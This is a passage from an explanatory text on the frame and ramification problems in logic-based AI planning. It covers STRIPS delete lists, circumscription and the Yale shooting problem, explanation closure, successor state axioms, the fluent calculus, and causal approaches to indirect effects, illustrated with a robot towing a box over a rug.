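The convention also saves memory. STRIPS searches through many possible states, each with hundreds of facts. It stores the initial facts once and, for each state, keeps one list of the initial facts that no longer apply and another of new facts.

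### Facts that depend on other facts

Some facts in a model follow from others. Suppose the model contains the positions of boxes B1 and B2, and STRIPS derives from these that B1 is next to B2. If the robot then pushes B1 across the room, the delete list removes B1's old position. But "B1 is next to B2" isn't on the delete list, so under the convention alone it would stay in the model.

The modeller could try to put every derived fact that an action might make false on the delete list, but would have to foresee everything the program might derive from a position. Nilsson and Fikes instead chose a set of *primitive* relations, including the positions of the robot and of objects, and defined all other relations in terms of these, so a delete list has to cover only the primitive facts. STRIPS stores each derived fact with the primitive facts that support it, and checks that these are all still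 in the model before using the derived fact. For example, once B1's old position has been deleted, STRIPS no longer uses the fact "B1 is next to B2" that was derived from it.

This is safe but sometimes discards a fact that is still true. Suppose the ring model lists which squares the rug covers, and the planner derives "the box is on the rug" from "box on 2". If the box is towed to square 3, which the rug also covers, the supporting fact is gone and the planner has to derive the same conclusion again from the new position. To avoid this kind of repeated work, Nilsson suggested that "block x is clear" should persist when a move involves neither x nor anything on top of it, as McCarthy (1985) reports in *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus*.

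The method works only for facts that the model explicitly derives from others. If the modeller enters "B1 is next to B2" as a primitive fact, nothing links it to the boxes' positions, so the model keeps it after the push.

### Shakey's rooms

The SRI robot, which became well known as Shakey, worked in surroundings that suited the convention. It was a cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers but no arm, so it could move things only by pushing them. Green described its world as one of large objects, such as boxes, wedges and cubes, roughly as big as the robot. Few things in these rooms changed unless the robot changed them, so Nilsson and Fikes could treat the walls and doors as fixed and expect changes only in the robot and the objects it pushed.

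Even there, the assumption sometimes failed. Green pointed out that a pushed object might hit another and move it, which would make his frame axiom for pushing false. He also expected errors in the pushed object's own position, because it could slip against the bumper, the floor wasn't uniform, and nobody had measured how the object's weight was distributed.

Green proposed handling all this with feedback instead of trying to write axioms that covered it. The robot would push the object, back up, look where it had ended up, and make a new plan if it was in the wrong place. He argued that the axioms could then be simpler and less accurate, which would also make the proofs shorter. His method compares each step's predicted result with the sensor readings, so it can correct an error in a box's position if the robot can measure that position well enough.

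### When the predicted state is true

The STRIPS rule is about what to keep on a list, and a fact can stay on the list after it has stopped being true. McCarthy made this distinction in his 1985 note. He wrote db(p,s) for "proposition p is in the database for situation s" and described the whole convention in one axiom. If an action's precondition is met, a proposition is in the database afterwards exactly when the action adds it, or when it was there before and the action doesn't delete it. If the precondition isn't met, the database stays the same. He used a separate symbol, holds(p,s), for what is true in the situation. (Successor state axioms have a similar form but are about what is true.)

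It took until the 1980s for anyone to state precisely when the database would match the world. Vladimir Lifschitz proved a theorem about this in 1987, and Abdulaziz and Lammich have restated it for planners that make the closed-world assumption. Their version, *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, compares each operator with a function that takes the state of the world before the real action to the state after it. The operator is *sound* if its description gets all the following right whenever its precondition is true. The table applies the conditions to a clockwise tow from square 0, first in the original ring model and then in one that also lists "the rug is clean" as true at the start:

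| Condition | Positions only | With "the rug is clean" added |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can carry out the action | Met | Met |
| Every fact on the add list is true afterwards | Met: robot and box are on 1 | Met |
| Every fact that the action deletes and doesn't add back is false afterwards | Met: robot and box are no longer on 0 | Met |
| Every fact that was false, and isn't on the add list, is still false | Met: robot and box are on no other square | Met |
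| Every fact that was true, and isn't on the delete list, is still true | Met: there are no such facts | **Not met: the rug was clean and is now dirty** |

The theorem is that if the initial description is true and every operator in the plan is sound, the agent can carry out the whole plan and everything in the predicted final state is true. With the closed-world assumption, this includes the negative facts.

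The proof goes through the plan one step at a time. The model's description is assumed to be true at the start. If the description is true before an action and the planner derives the action's precondition from it, the precondition is also true in the world, so the agent can carry out the action. Each fact in the next description is there because the action added or deleted it, or because the convention left it unchanged. The conditions in the table cover all these cases, so the next description is also true, and the same argument applies to each remaining step.

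### One missing deletion

In the original ring model, all 20 moves are sound, because soundness concerns only the model's own facts.

If the modeller adds "the rug is clean" but no tow deletes it, the eight moves that touch the rug become unsound: the clockwise tows from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the counterclockwise tows from 4, 3, 2 and 1. The four-tow plan consists entirely of these moves, so the theorem no longer guarantees its prediction. The six counterclockwise tows from 0 to 4 remain sound, so the theorem still guarantees the prediction for that route, including that the rug is clean.

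Lifschitz noticed the general problem by early 1985. According to a later version of *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus*, he pointed out that adding a true proposition to a STRIPS database can make the system unstable, unless actions delete the proposition when it stops being true.

To repair the model, the modeller has to delete "the rug is clean" in the eight moves that touch the rug and keep it in the other 12. Deleting it in every tow, including those over bare floor, would have been cautious in the original STRIPS, because Nilsson and Fikes used the delete list both for facts that are no longer true and for those that the planner "cannot be sure" about. They accepted that their rules might sometimes delete too much. But in a planner that makes the closed-world assumption, a deleted fact counts as false. The rug would count as dirty after a tow from square 7 to square 6, so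 the other 12 moves would be unsound instead. If the goal included a clean rug, the planner would find no plan, although the counterclockwise route achieves it.

Some missing deletions are easier to notice. In *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, Foo, Peppas and Zhang describe a robot that takes block d off block f and puts it on the table. If the modeller forgets to delete "d is on f", the model has d on both the table and f, and also lists f as having nothing on it. Anyone who knows about blocks can see this is impossible.

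Foo and colleagues look for such impossible combinations automatically. After an action, a fact it has added and a fact it has deleted shouldn't both be true, so each such pair suggests a rule, such as "a block can't be both on the table and on another block". Some of the suggested rules don't hold in general. For moving a block from one stack to another, the method suggests nine rules, including that two blocks can't both be clear. That rule is false when there are two separate stacks, because each has a clear block on top, so somebody still has to choose the right rules.

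This wouldn't catch the mistake about the rug, because no tow adds or deletes anything about cleanness, and so the lists contain no basis for a rule connecting the robot's position with the state of the rug. "Robot on 2" and "the rug is clean" are also compatible in the model.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their version of the theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They also used it to verify programs that check whether a plan is correct, for problems written in the STRIPS part of PDDL or in the internal format of the planner Fast Downward. This rules out errors in the argument and in the checking method, which matters because long plans are tedious to check by hand.

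To apply the theorem to PDDL, they prove that every well-formed action description is sound. In the proof, the function that stands for the real action comes from the description itself. It deletes what the description deletes, adds what it adds, and leaves everything else unchanged. A description always matches a world defined this way, but the modeller still has to find out whether it matches what a particular robot does on a particular floor. Given the ring model with the missing deletion and the goal "box on 4 and the rug is clean", a verified checker would correctly accept the four clockwise tows.

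## Can logic justify the assumption that nothing else changes?

STRIPS handles persistence with a rule for editing a list of facts, without using logic. That works well when the list is complete. A robot that knows only part of its surroundings has to reason about what stays the same, so logicians looked for a premise that would let a program prove, for example, that the telephone is still there after the look-up. Some tried a general preference for outcomes with few changes. Others had the modeller list everything that could cause a given change.

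### A preference for few abnormalities

Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion. Everyday reasoning is *nonmonotonic*, because a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of someone who typically meets an adviser on Thursdays. This person expects a meeting next Thursday, but stops expecting it on learning that the adviser will be out of town. The closed-world assumption is nonmonotonic too, because entering "c teaches B" in the school database removes the conclusion that c doesn't teach B. Reiter had already discussed it in 1978 alongside persistence, another assumption that programs make by default.

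McCarthy proposed to handle persistence with circumscription, his method of giving a property as few instances as possible. Let Ab(f,a,s) mean that doing action a in situation s is abnormal for fact f, in that it makes f stop being true. A single axiom then covers every fact and every action:

Holds(f,s) ∧ ¬Ab(f,a,s) → Holds(f,do(a,s))

In words, a true fact stays true unless the action is abnormal for it. This doesn't yet prove that anything persists, because no axiom identifies the normal cases. Circumscribing Ab adds the assumption that there are no more abnormal cases than the other axioms require.

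In logic, a *model* of the axioms is a complete way things could turn out that makes all the axioms true, which is different from a task model. A model is *minimal* if no other model lacks at least one of its abnormalities without having any new ones. A statement follows from the circumscribed axioms if it is true in every minimal model.

Suppose John wakes up and then eats breakfast, and the only effect axiom is that he is awake after waking up. Nothing requires eating breakfast to be abnormal with respect to being awake, so the minimal models contain no abnormalities, and John is still awake in all of them. The modeller doesn't have to write a frame axiom saying that eating breakfast leaves him awake.

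### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale University, tried the method on a story with three actions. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots. Their victim was a person, but later writers usually made it a turkey called Fred. The story has four axioms:

1. The turkey is alive in S0.
2. The gun is loaded after any loading action.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting is abnormal for "alive", and the turkey is dead afterwards.
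4. A true fact stays true unless the action is abnormal for it.

The three actions lead to the situations S1 = do(load,S0), S2 = do(wait,S1) and S3 = do(shoot,S2). No axiom mentions waiting, so it should change nothing, and the turkey should die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Alive | Alive |
| S1, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
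| S2, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, **gun not loaded** |
| S3, after shooting | **Dead**, gun loaded | **Alive**, gun not loaded |
| The only abnormality | Shooting, for "alive" | Waiting, for "loaded" |

(In the intended model, the gun is still loaded after the shot, because the axioms omit the fact that firing uses up the bullet.)

Every model has at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes shooting abnormal for "alive". If it isn't, it was loaded in S1 and stopped being loaded, so by axiom 4 waiting was abnormal for "loaded". Each of the two models has exactly one abnormality, and a different one, so both are minimal. Choosing the model with the fewest abnormalities wouldn't favor either one.

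A statement follows from the circumscribed axioms only if it is true in both models. These axioms therefore imply that the turkey is alive until the shot, but afterwards only that it is alive or dead.

The two models come from assuming that as little as possible is abnormal, but applying that assumption in a different order. Reasoning forward from S0 and assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens leads to the intended model. Someone who reasons backward from the end instead assumes that the shot wasn't abnormal for "alive", deduces that the gun wasn't loaded, and has to conclude that it became unloaded during the wait. People prefer the first model, in which the abnormality comes as late as possible. Circumscription in its published forms couldn't express this preference, because it compared models only by which abnormalities they contain. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes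 with Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic.

Yoav Shoham and Lifschitz were already working on repairs. Shoham designed a logic that postpones abnormalities, and Lifschitz changed circumscription so that a modeller could give earlier situations priority. Hanks and McDermott accepted that such methods gave the right answer, but thought people were choosing the preference to fit a conclusion they already had. They said the circumscription axioms then became "hopefully harmless decorations" on a theory whose real content was the preference. They also noted that late abnormalities aren't always the most plausible. If several years pass between loading and shooting, it is reasonable to think the gun is no longer loaded.

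The unintended model is strange because a gun becomes unloaded while nobody touches it. Minimization allows this because it doesn't require a change to have a cause.

### Listing the possible causes

A modeller can exclude the self-unloading gun by writing down what can unload a gun. Andrew Haas proposed axioms of this kind in 1987, and Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed the idea under the name *explanation closure*. An explanation closure axiom lists every action that could cause a given change. For a robot that can carry things, one such axiom is

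Holding(x,s) ∧ ¬Holding(x,do(a,s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)

If the robot was holding x before an action and isn't afterwards, the action was putting x down or dropping it.

Suppose the robot is holding object B and walks to another room. If it no longer had B, then by the axiom the walk would have to be a putting-down or a dropping. But under the unique names assumption, applied here to actions, a walk is neither. This is a contradiction, so the robot still has B. The proof uses only ordinary deduction, with no defaults and no comparison of models.

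Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, solves the Yale shooting problem by specifying which actions can unload a gun. In his version, Joe loads the gun between times 4 and 6 and fires it between times 10 and 12. Schubert assumes that a loaded gun can become unloaded only if Joe fires it, unloads it or spins its cylinder. Joe does none of these between 6 and 10, so the gun is still loaded when he fires, and the turkey dies.

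This proof also needs the premise that loading and firing are Joe's only actions, which Schubert calls *action closure*. Adding the sentence "between loading and firing, another action either did or did not take place" would make most readers doubt that the gun was still loaded. But the sentence is true whatever happens, so adding it can't invalidate any conclusion in a reasonable logic. Schubert argues that readers assume action closure because they trust storytellers to mention everything relevant. With a plan, the planner has to make the assumption true, for example by being the only one in the room, which is hard for a robot that shares an office with people.

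Explanation closure also gives the right result in some cases of ignorance where circumscription doesn't. Suppose the robot drops a cup that breaks if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether it is. The modeller can add an axiom that a cup breaks only if the robot drops it. The axioms then imply neither that the cup broke nor that it didn't, which is correct. Circumscription, by minimizing abnormal changes, implies that the cup is intact and therefore wasn't fragile.

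Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas (1996), in *Explaining Explanation Closure*, replied that only some kinds of circumscription have this fault. Their own version, PMON, minimizes the occasions on which an action is *allowed* to change a fact, using only the action descriptions. It also leaves open whether the cup broke.

### Successor state axioms

Schubert wrote his closure axioms by hand. In 1991, Reiter published a way to derive them from the effect axioms and combine the two. For a fluent F, let γ⁺(a,s) be a formula that covers every case in which doing a in s makes F true, and let γ⁻(a,s) do the same for making F false. The effect axioms for F then amount to two statements:

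γ⁺(a,s) → F(do(a,s))

γ⁻(a,s) → ¬F(do(a,s))

The next step is to assume that the modeller has left out no cause of a change in F. This completeness assumption supplies two closure axioms:

¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a,s)) → γ⁺(a,s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a,s)) → γ⁻(a,s)

As long as no action makes F both true and false at once, the four statements are together equivalent to one *successor state axiom*:

F(do(a,s)) ≡ γ⁺(a,s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a,s))

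where ≡ means "if and only if". F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was already true and the action didn't make it false. If neither γ⁺ nor γ⁻ applies, the axiom reduces to F(do(a,s)) ≡ F(s), so F keeps its value. (This version leaves out preconditions and assumes that the agent can carry out the action.)

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, illustrates the method with a murder. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, she drinks it, and she dies of poisoning. The tea wasn't poisoned beforehand. The story needs two fluents:

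| Fluent | γ⁺: what makes it true | γ⁻: what makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| x is poisoned | Someone mixes something poisoned into x | Nothing |
| x is alive | Nothing | x drinks something poisoned |

The aunt was alive at the start, and mixing isn't drinking, so she was still alive when the milk went in. She then died, so the tea she drank was poisoned. It wasn't poisoned at the start, so the milk must have been. The axioms therefore support reasoning backwards from a death to its cause, as well as forwards. But the proof depends on the assumption that tea can't be poisoned any other way. If the nephew had stirred it with a poisoned spoon, the same axioms would still prove that the milk was poisoned.

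### How many axioms this saves

Reiter's method needs one successor state axiom per fluent, instead of up to one frame axiom for every pair of an action and a fluent. On the ring, "robot on 3" becomes true after a clockwise tow from 2 or a counterclockwise tow from 4, and false after a tow in either direction from 3. Four moves can change each of the 20 position facts, so the 20 axioms contain the same 80 changes that the modeller had to describe anyway, and the 320 frame axioms are no longer needed.

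There is a similar saving when the model grows. Adding a fluent for whether the lamp is on takes one new axiom, compared with 20 frame axioms: the lamp is on after an action if and only if it was on before. Adding an action for ringing a bell, which took another 21 frame axioms, takes no new successor state axioms because it doesn't change any of the fluents. The program only has to distinguish bell-ringing from the other actions.

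The method saves so much space because most fluents have few causes, while most actions leave many fluents unchanged. Schubert therefore argued that closure axioms should take up about as much space as the effect axioms. He admitted that this was an empirical claim about the models people naturally write, and doubted that anyone could make it fully precise.

### Why the solution works only "sometimes"

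The title of Reiter's 1991 paper describes his approach as "a simple solution (sometimes)". The derivation needs a complete and exact condition for each change, and modellers can't always supply one. Some changes are indirect effects that follow from general laws and appear in no effect axiom. Others depend on details that the model leaves out.

In Schubert's example, a robot that goes to an object x ends up next to x, but it may also end up next to other objects near x, depending on its exact path. If the modeller wrote that the robot comes to be next to an object if and only if it goes to that object, the axiom would wrongly exclude these other objects. The modeller could still write a correct closure axiom, in which the robot comes to be next to an object only if it goes to that object or to something near it. Going to the object is then sufficient for the change, and going to it or to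 something near it is necessary, but no single condition is both. Schubert therefore kept effect axioms and closure axioms separate.

Reiter made modest claims for the method. In *The Situation Calculus Ontology* (1997), he described most of his work on actions as "axiom-hacking", meaning that he wrote down sentences that seemed intuitively correct without first defining which worlds they were meant to describe. He thought defining the worlds first was better in principle, but his group was more interested in what it could build with a solution that was "perhaps not completely general". It went on to develop GOLOG, a family of programming languages that researchers have used to control robots.

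### A proof that the dirty rug is clean

Even when the method applies, someone has to get γ⁺ and γ⁻ right. Suppose the robot on the ring can also vacuum the rug and spill coffee on it. The modeller thinks about what affects the rug, lists these two actions, and overlooks the wheels. With Clean(s) for "the rug is clean in s", the successor state axiom is

Clean(do(a,s)) ≡ a = vacuum ∨ (Clean(s) ∧ ¬(a = spill))

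The rug is clean in S0, and the robot makes four clockwise tows. A tow isn't a spill, so the axiom gives Clean(do(tow-cw,S0)). Applying it three more times gives

Clean(do(tow-cw, do(tow-cw, do(tow-cw, do(tow-cw, S0)))))

This is a theorem, although on the real floor the robot has just driven across squares 1, 2 and 3 with dirty wheels.

The false conclusion comes from the completeness assumption. With only the effect axioms for vacuuming and spilling, a planner couldn't prove anything about the rug after a tow, so if it needed a clean rug, it couldn't prove that either route was safe. The closure axiom lets it prove that both routes are safe. Someone who later finds the rug dirty, without knowing what the robot has done, can also use the axiom to prove that the robot spilled coffee.

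Reiter's method makes the mistake easier to find. In STRIPS, the ways the rug can get dirty are spread across the delete lists of all the actions, whereas Reiter's method puts them in one formula. A cleaner who read "the only thing that dirties this rug is spilling coffee" might well object. To fix the mistake, the modeller only has to add tows that touch the rug to γ⁻. The axiom makes explicit the assumption that every cause is listed, but it can't guarantee that the assumption is true.

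Schubert's defence is that all axioms about the world are fallible, including effect axioms. People who formalize the Yale shooting problem usually assume without comment that firing a loaded gun kills the turkey, although guns can jam. He thinks it is enough for a closure axiom to be a "practical certainty", and that an agent should revise its axioms when they prove wrong. If he paints a wall blue and it dries green, he will change his effect axiom. If a prankster repaints it while his back is turned, he will change his list of what happened. This policy is sensible for a wall he will look at again, but it gives less protection when the agent has no reason to look, or when it discovers the error only after the damage is done.

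### Carrying many facts forward at once

With successor state axioms, the modeller has less to write, but a program still has to carry each fact forward separately, as it did with frame axioms. Thielscher calls this the *inferential* frame problem, as opposed to the *representational* problem of having too many axioms to write.

Thielscher's answer is the *fluent calculus*, which treats a whole state as a single expression. The symbol ∘ joins facts together, and a variable can stand for everything else that is true, known or unknown. For the ring, the initial state could be

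State(S0) = On(robot,0) ∘ On(box,0) ∘ z

A *state update axiom* describes how an action changes this expression. A clockwise tow takes out the two old positions and puts in the new ones:

State(do(tow-cw,S0)) = On(robot,1) ∘ On(box,1) ∘ z

Everything in z carries over in one step, whether it is one fact or a thousand. This is similar to how STRIPS copies its list, but it happens within ordinary logic and works even if the program has no information about what is in z.

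Thielscher shows how to derive state update axioms mechanically from effect axioms, provided that each action has a definite outcome and finitely many effects. He also proves that the result is essentially equivalent to using successor state axioms. The fluent calculus therefore rests on the same assumption about causes and yields the same conclusions faster. If "the rug is clean" is part of z, it still holds after the robot crosses the rug.

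### Does common sense need nonmonotonic logic?

Haas, Schubert and Reiter had shown that ordinary logic could handle examples that many researchers had thought required something new. In 1997, researchers still disagreed about whether it could handle common sense in general, and the Swedish computer scientist Erik Sandewall chaired an online debate among them.

In Sandewall's *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*, Pat Hayes, who had described the frame problem with McCarthy in 1969, argued that it was a product of the situation calculus, whose axioms are built on situations and do(a,s). Murray Shanahan replied that the problem arises in any logic that describes the effects of actions. Ernest Davis had evidence for both sides. In his theory of physical processes, a quantity changes at a rate equal to the sum of the influences on it, so the same law explains why it changes and why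 it stays constant when the influences cancel out. He needed no frame axioms for such quantities, but he did need one for properties that change in jumps. His law also depends on a complete list of influences. If the model of a water tank omits a leak, the predicted level stays constant while the tank empties.

Other contributors, in Sandewall's *Ontologies of Actions and Change* (1997), discussed what happens when a modeller adds to a description. Lifschitz pointed out that special-purpose languages for describing actions are nonmonotonic, so nobody can translate them into classical logic one sentence at a time. On the ring, a modeller using such a language could just add the sentence "towing the box across the rug dirties it". In classical logic, that sentence contradicts the old successor state axiom, so the modeller has to replace the axiom. Michael Gelfond expected default logics to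 handle such additions better in the long run. But he called it an open question whether common sense needs them, and said that those who favoured ordinary logic could be right.

Patrick Doherty suggested in the same debate that the disagreement might be a "non-issue". A nonmonotonic assumption can be part of the formal theory, as in circumscription, or it can stay outside and guide the people who write the axioms. This seems right about Reiter's solution. All reasoning from the successor state axioms is monotonic. But the step that produces them is nonmonotonic, because adding one effect axiom changes the result and can remove an old theorem.

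Mathematical results also support Doherty's view. McIlraith (1997) proved in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* that a suitable form of circumscription produces exactly Reiter's axioms when no laws give actions indirect effects. PMON likewise reduces to a set of ordinary axioms, and Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, uses a form of circumscription that reduces to replacing "if" with "if and only if". Schubert still saw a need for nonmonotonic or probabilistic methods where an action can fail for more reasons than anyone could list.

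The practical difference for a modeller is that with PMON, a program rewrites the closure axioms whenever the action descriptions change, which prevents mistakes such as updating one axiom and forgetting another. But the program derives the axioms from the effects in those descriptions, so if none of them mentions that towing dirties the rug, the generated axiom will have the same gap as the one written by hand.

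## Can an agent infer effects that nobody wrote down?

All the methods so far start from a list of each action's effects, but one change often leads to others. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, imagines someone flipping a switch. The only direct effect is that the switch moves. But then a light goes out, somebody walks into a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm. The *ramification problem* is how to account for indirect effects like these, which the action description doesn't state.

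An action's indirect effects depend on the rest of the state, so listing them all in the action description can take many rules. Suppose ten lamps share a main switch, each lamp also has its own switch, and a lamp is on if and only if both the main switch and its own switch are closed. By Thielscher's count, a full description of toggling the main switch needs a separate rule for each of the 2,048 combinations of the eleven switches' positions.

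The alternative is to write down general laws, such as the one about when a lamp is on, and let a program work out what follows from them. These laws are called *constraints*, and they hold in every state. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) points out that a constraint isn't tied to any particular action, so it applies to all of them.

### A room with two ducts

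Ginsberg and Smith (1988), in *Reasoning About Action II*, describe a living room with two ventilation ducts under the floor. A plant stands on duct 2, and a television sits on the bottom shelf of a bookcase. The model also lists as facts that duct 2 is blocked, that the room isn't stuffy and that nothing obscures the picture on the wall. Its constraints include these:

- An object is in only one place at a time.
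- Anything on a duct blocks it.
- The room is stuffy if and only if both ducts are blocked.
- The picture is obscured if and only if something is on the table.

Suppose a robot's only action is moving an object to a new place, and the action's only stated effect is that the object is now there. If the robot moves the television onto duct 1, a STRIPS-style planner would replace the television's old position with the new one and keep "the room isn't stuffy", because the action doesn't delete it. But if the plant stays on the other duct, both ducts are now blocked, and the room becomes stuffy.

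### Keeping as many old facts as possible

Ginsberg and Smith's method, which they first set out in *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), uses the constraints to find such effects:

1. Mark the constraints as protected, so that the program never drops them.
2. Add the action's stated effect to the description.
3. If this causes a contradiction, drop just enough of the old facts to remove it. Each way of doing so gives a *possible world*.
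4. If there are several possible worlds, keep only the facts that are in all of them.

In symbols, let S be the old description, P the constraints in it, and C the stated effect. A possible world is a consistent set T with

C ∪ P ⊆ T ⊆ S ∪ C

to which no further fact from S can be added without a contradiction. The result of the action is the intersection of all such sets.

If the robot moves the television to the table, there is one possible world. The program drops "television on the bottom shelf" and "the picture isn't obscured", then derives that the picture is obscured.

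Moving the television to duct 1 is less clear-cut. Given the constraints, its new position conflicts with three groups of old facts:

- the television is on the bottom shelf
- the room isn't stuffy, and duct 2 is blocked
- the room isn't stuffy, and the plant is on duct 2

The program has to drop at least one fact from each group. It can do this in two ways without dropping more than it needs to:

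| | First possible world | Second possible world |
|---|---|---|
| Facts dropped | Television on the shelf; room not stuffy | Television on the shelf; plant on duct 2; duct 2 blocked |
| Outcome | The plant stays and the room becomes stuffy | The plant leaves duct 2 and the room stays fresh |

Ginsberg and Smith point out that the second outcome, though it sounds odd, might happen if the plant is light enough for the ventilation to push it off the duct. Their model doesn't include the plant's weight, so the program takes the intersection and drops all four facts. It no longer wrongly concludes that the air is fresh, and it can prove that the room is stuffy if the plant is still on duct 2, but it can't predict which of the two outcomes will happen.

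### Aunt Agatha's living room

Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, found cases where the method goes wrong. In her examples, a robot called Tyro moves things for Aunt Agatha in a similar room, where each duct can hold one object.

In one example, a newspaper is on duct 2 and Tyro moves the television to duct 1. If the model lists "the room isn't stuffy", there are two possible worlds, as before. A modeller might reasonably leave this fact out, because it follows from the positions of the objects. The method then finds only one world, in which the room becomes stuffy. The two descriptions contain the same information but lead to different predictions.

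In another example, the television is on duct 1, a birdcage is on duct 2 and a magazine is on the floor. The model doesn't list the newspaper's position, but the newspaper must be on the floor because both ducts are taken. Tyro then moves the television to the floor. The program still records that the magazine is on the floor, but it can no longer prove that the newspaper is there too, because duct 1 is now free. Winslett accepts that a strong draught might carry a newspaper onto the duct, but then it could carry the magazine as well.

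The method can also reach a false conclusion. Agatha asks Tyro to put the television on one of the ducts, so the program adds "television on duct 1 or duct 2". She then specifies duct 1, so the program adds "television on duct 1" and keeps the "or" statement, since the two are consistent. When she asks Tyro to take the television off duct 1, the program drops "television on duct 1" but keeps the "or" statement, and concludes that the television is on duct 2.

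Winslett argued that the method makes the smallest change to the *description* of the world, which may not be the smallest change to the world. She also objected to taking the intersection of the possible worlds, because it discards too much. In Ginsberg and Smith's room, for example, either the plant is on duct 2 or the air is fresh in both possible worlds. The intersection no longer implies this, because the constraints allow something else to be blocking duct 2.

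Her alternative, the *possible models approach*, considers every complete state that fits the description and changes as few facts in each as possible, whether or not the modeller listed them. It gives the same two outcomes for the newspaper on duct 2 however the modeller words the description. But when Tyro moves the television from duct 1 to the floor, the approach allows six outcomes, and in three of them the birdcage moves from one duct to the other. To get only the expected outcome, Winslett had to add a rule, not contained in the constraints, that objects should stay where they are if a change in blockage or stuffiness would be enough.

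### From "implies" to "causes"

A smaller example from Thielscher shows more clearly what is missing. A lamp is on if and only if two switches are both closed. Switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the lamp is off. When someone closes switch 1, either the lamp turning on or switch 2 springing open would satisfy the constraint. Each involves one extra change, so a preference for small changes doesn't rule out the second.

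The constraint implies that if switch 1 is closed and the lamp is off, then switch 2 is open. Someone who looks at the lamp can use this to infer the position of switch 2. But it doesn't mean that closing switch 1 can open switch 2.

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, therefore proposed that an indirect effect should be a change that the action *causes*, not just one that its performance implies. One of their examples is the law that anything walking is alive. Killing a turkey stops it walking, but nobody can revive a dead turkey by making it walk. They write the law as a causal rule from "not alive" to "not walking", which a program can't use in reverse. They also show that Winslett's definition allows a switch to move by itself in a similar circuit, while theirs doesn't. Constraints can also make an action impossible, which is part of the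 qualification problem.

Thielscher's version uses *causal relationships*, such as "closing switch 1 causes the lamp to turn on if switch 2 is closed". The program makes the action's direct changes first, then applies these relationships one at a time until all the constraints hold. A program can generate the relationships from the constraints and a list of which fluents can influence which others, so the modeller doesn't have to write them by hand. For the main switch with ten lamps, this takes 40 relationships instead of 2,048 rules.

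In the room with the ducts, the modeller could specify that an object's position can influence whether a duct is blocked, and that blocked ducts can influence stuffiness. Moving the television then works like this:

| Step | Change | Constraint not yet satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves the television | It is on duct 1 and no longer on the shelf | Anything on a duct blocks it |
| An object on duct 1 causes it to be blocked | Duct 1 is blocked | The room is stuffy if and only if both ducts are blocked |
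| Blocking duct 1 causes stuffiness if duct 2 is blocked | The room is stuffy | None |

The plant stays where it is because moving it is the only influence on its position that the modeller listed. Someone who thinks the ventilation could push it off the duct would have to add that influence.

### Why the smallest change can be wrong

Before these causal methods, some researchers divided fluents into two classes and preferred changes in one class to changes in the other. This works for the two switches, since the modeller can specify that a change in the lamp is preferred to a change in a switch. Thielscher showed that it fails when an electrically operated relay can pull switch 2 open. Switch 2 should stay as it is when the lamp could change instead, but it should move when the relay is on. Neither class fits both cases, whereas causal relationships can treat the switch differently in each.

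Thielscher's next example adds a light detector that stays on once triggered. Closing switch 1 completes the lamp's circuit, but it also turns on the relay, which opens switch 2 and cuts the lamp off again. The lamp may flash before this happens, and the detector may register the flash. The two possible outcomes differ only in whether the detector has come on. A method that allows only the smallest change would leave the detector off. Thielscher's method finds both outcomes, because it can represent the lamp turning on, triggering the detector and then turning off. He argues that a method should exclude changes that have no cause, even if this sometimes allows more changes than necessary.

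Applying effects one at a time can also create problems. In Thielscher's later *Reasoning About Actions*, someone lifts both ends of a table at once with a bowl of soup on it. If the program updates the left end first, the table is briefly tilted in the model, and the program may wrongly infer that the soup has stained the tablecloth. To prevent this, Thielscher separates constraints that can never fail, even for an instant, from those that can fail briefly while things settle. The program always satisfies the constraints that can never fail before it applies an effect that takes time, such as soup spilling or a room becoming stuffy. According to *Reasoning about Action* (2011), the main causal methods still could not handle infinite chains of indirect effects, such as a buzzer that keeps switching itself on and off.

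*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) uses a simpler approach. An action adds and deletes only the facts that its rule names. A logical reasoner then derives the indirect effects, which are everything that follows from the updated facts and general laws. If the modeller had entered "the room isn't stuffy" as a fact, moving the television would produce a contradiction. The system would report it rather than move the plant or drop the fact to restore consistency. This seems useful for finding mistakes in a model, although someone then has to correct them.

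### Back to the rug

A constraint can also make up for the missing effect on the ring, where the modeller forgot that towing dirties the rug. Suppose the model lists the rug's squares and says that the robot's wheels are dirty. The modeller adds the constraint that the rug is dirty if a robot with dirty wheels is on a square the rug covers, and specifies that the robot's position can influence whether the rug is clean. With Thielscher's method, the first clockwise tow then makes the rug dirty, and by persistence it is still dirty when the robot reaches square 4. The modeller doesn't have to edit the tow actions, and the constraint also covers any action added later, such as driving without the box.

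Ginsberg and Smith's method would do worse with the same constraint. After the first tow, it would produce three possible worlds: the rug is dirty, the wheels are clean, or the rug no longer covers square 1. So the method would no longer conclude that the rug is clean, but it couldn't prove that the rug is dirty.

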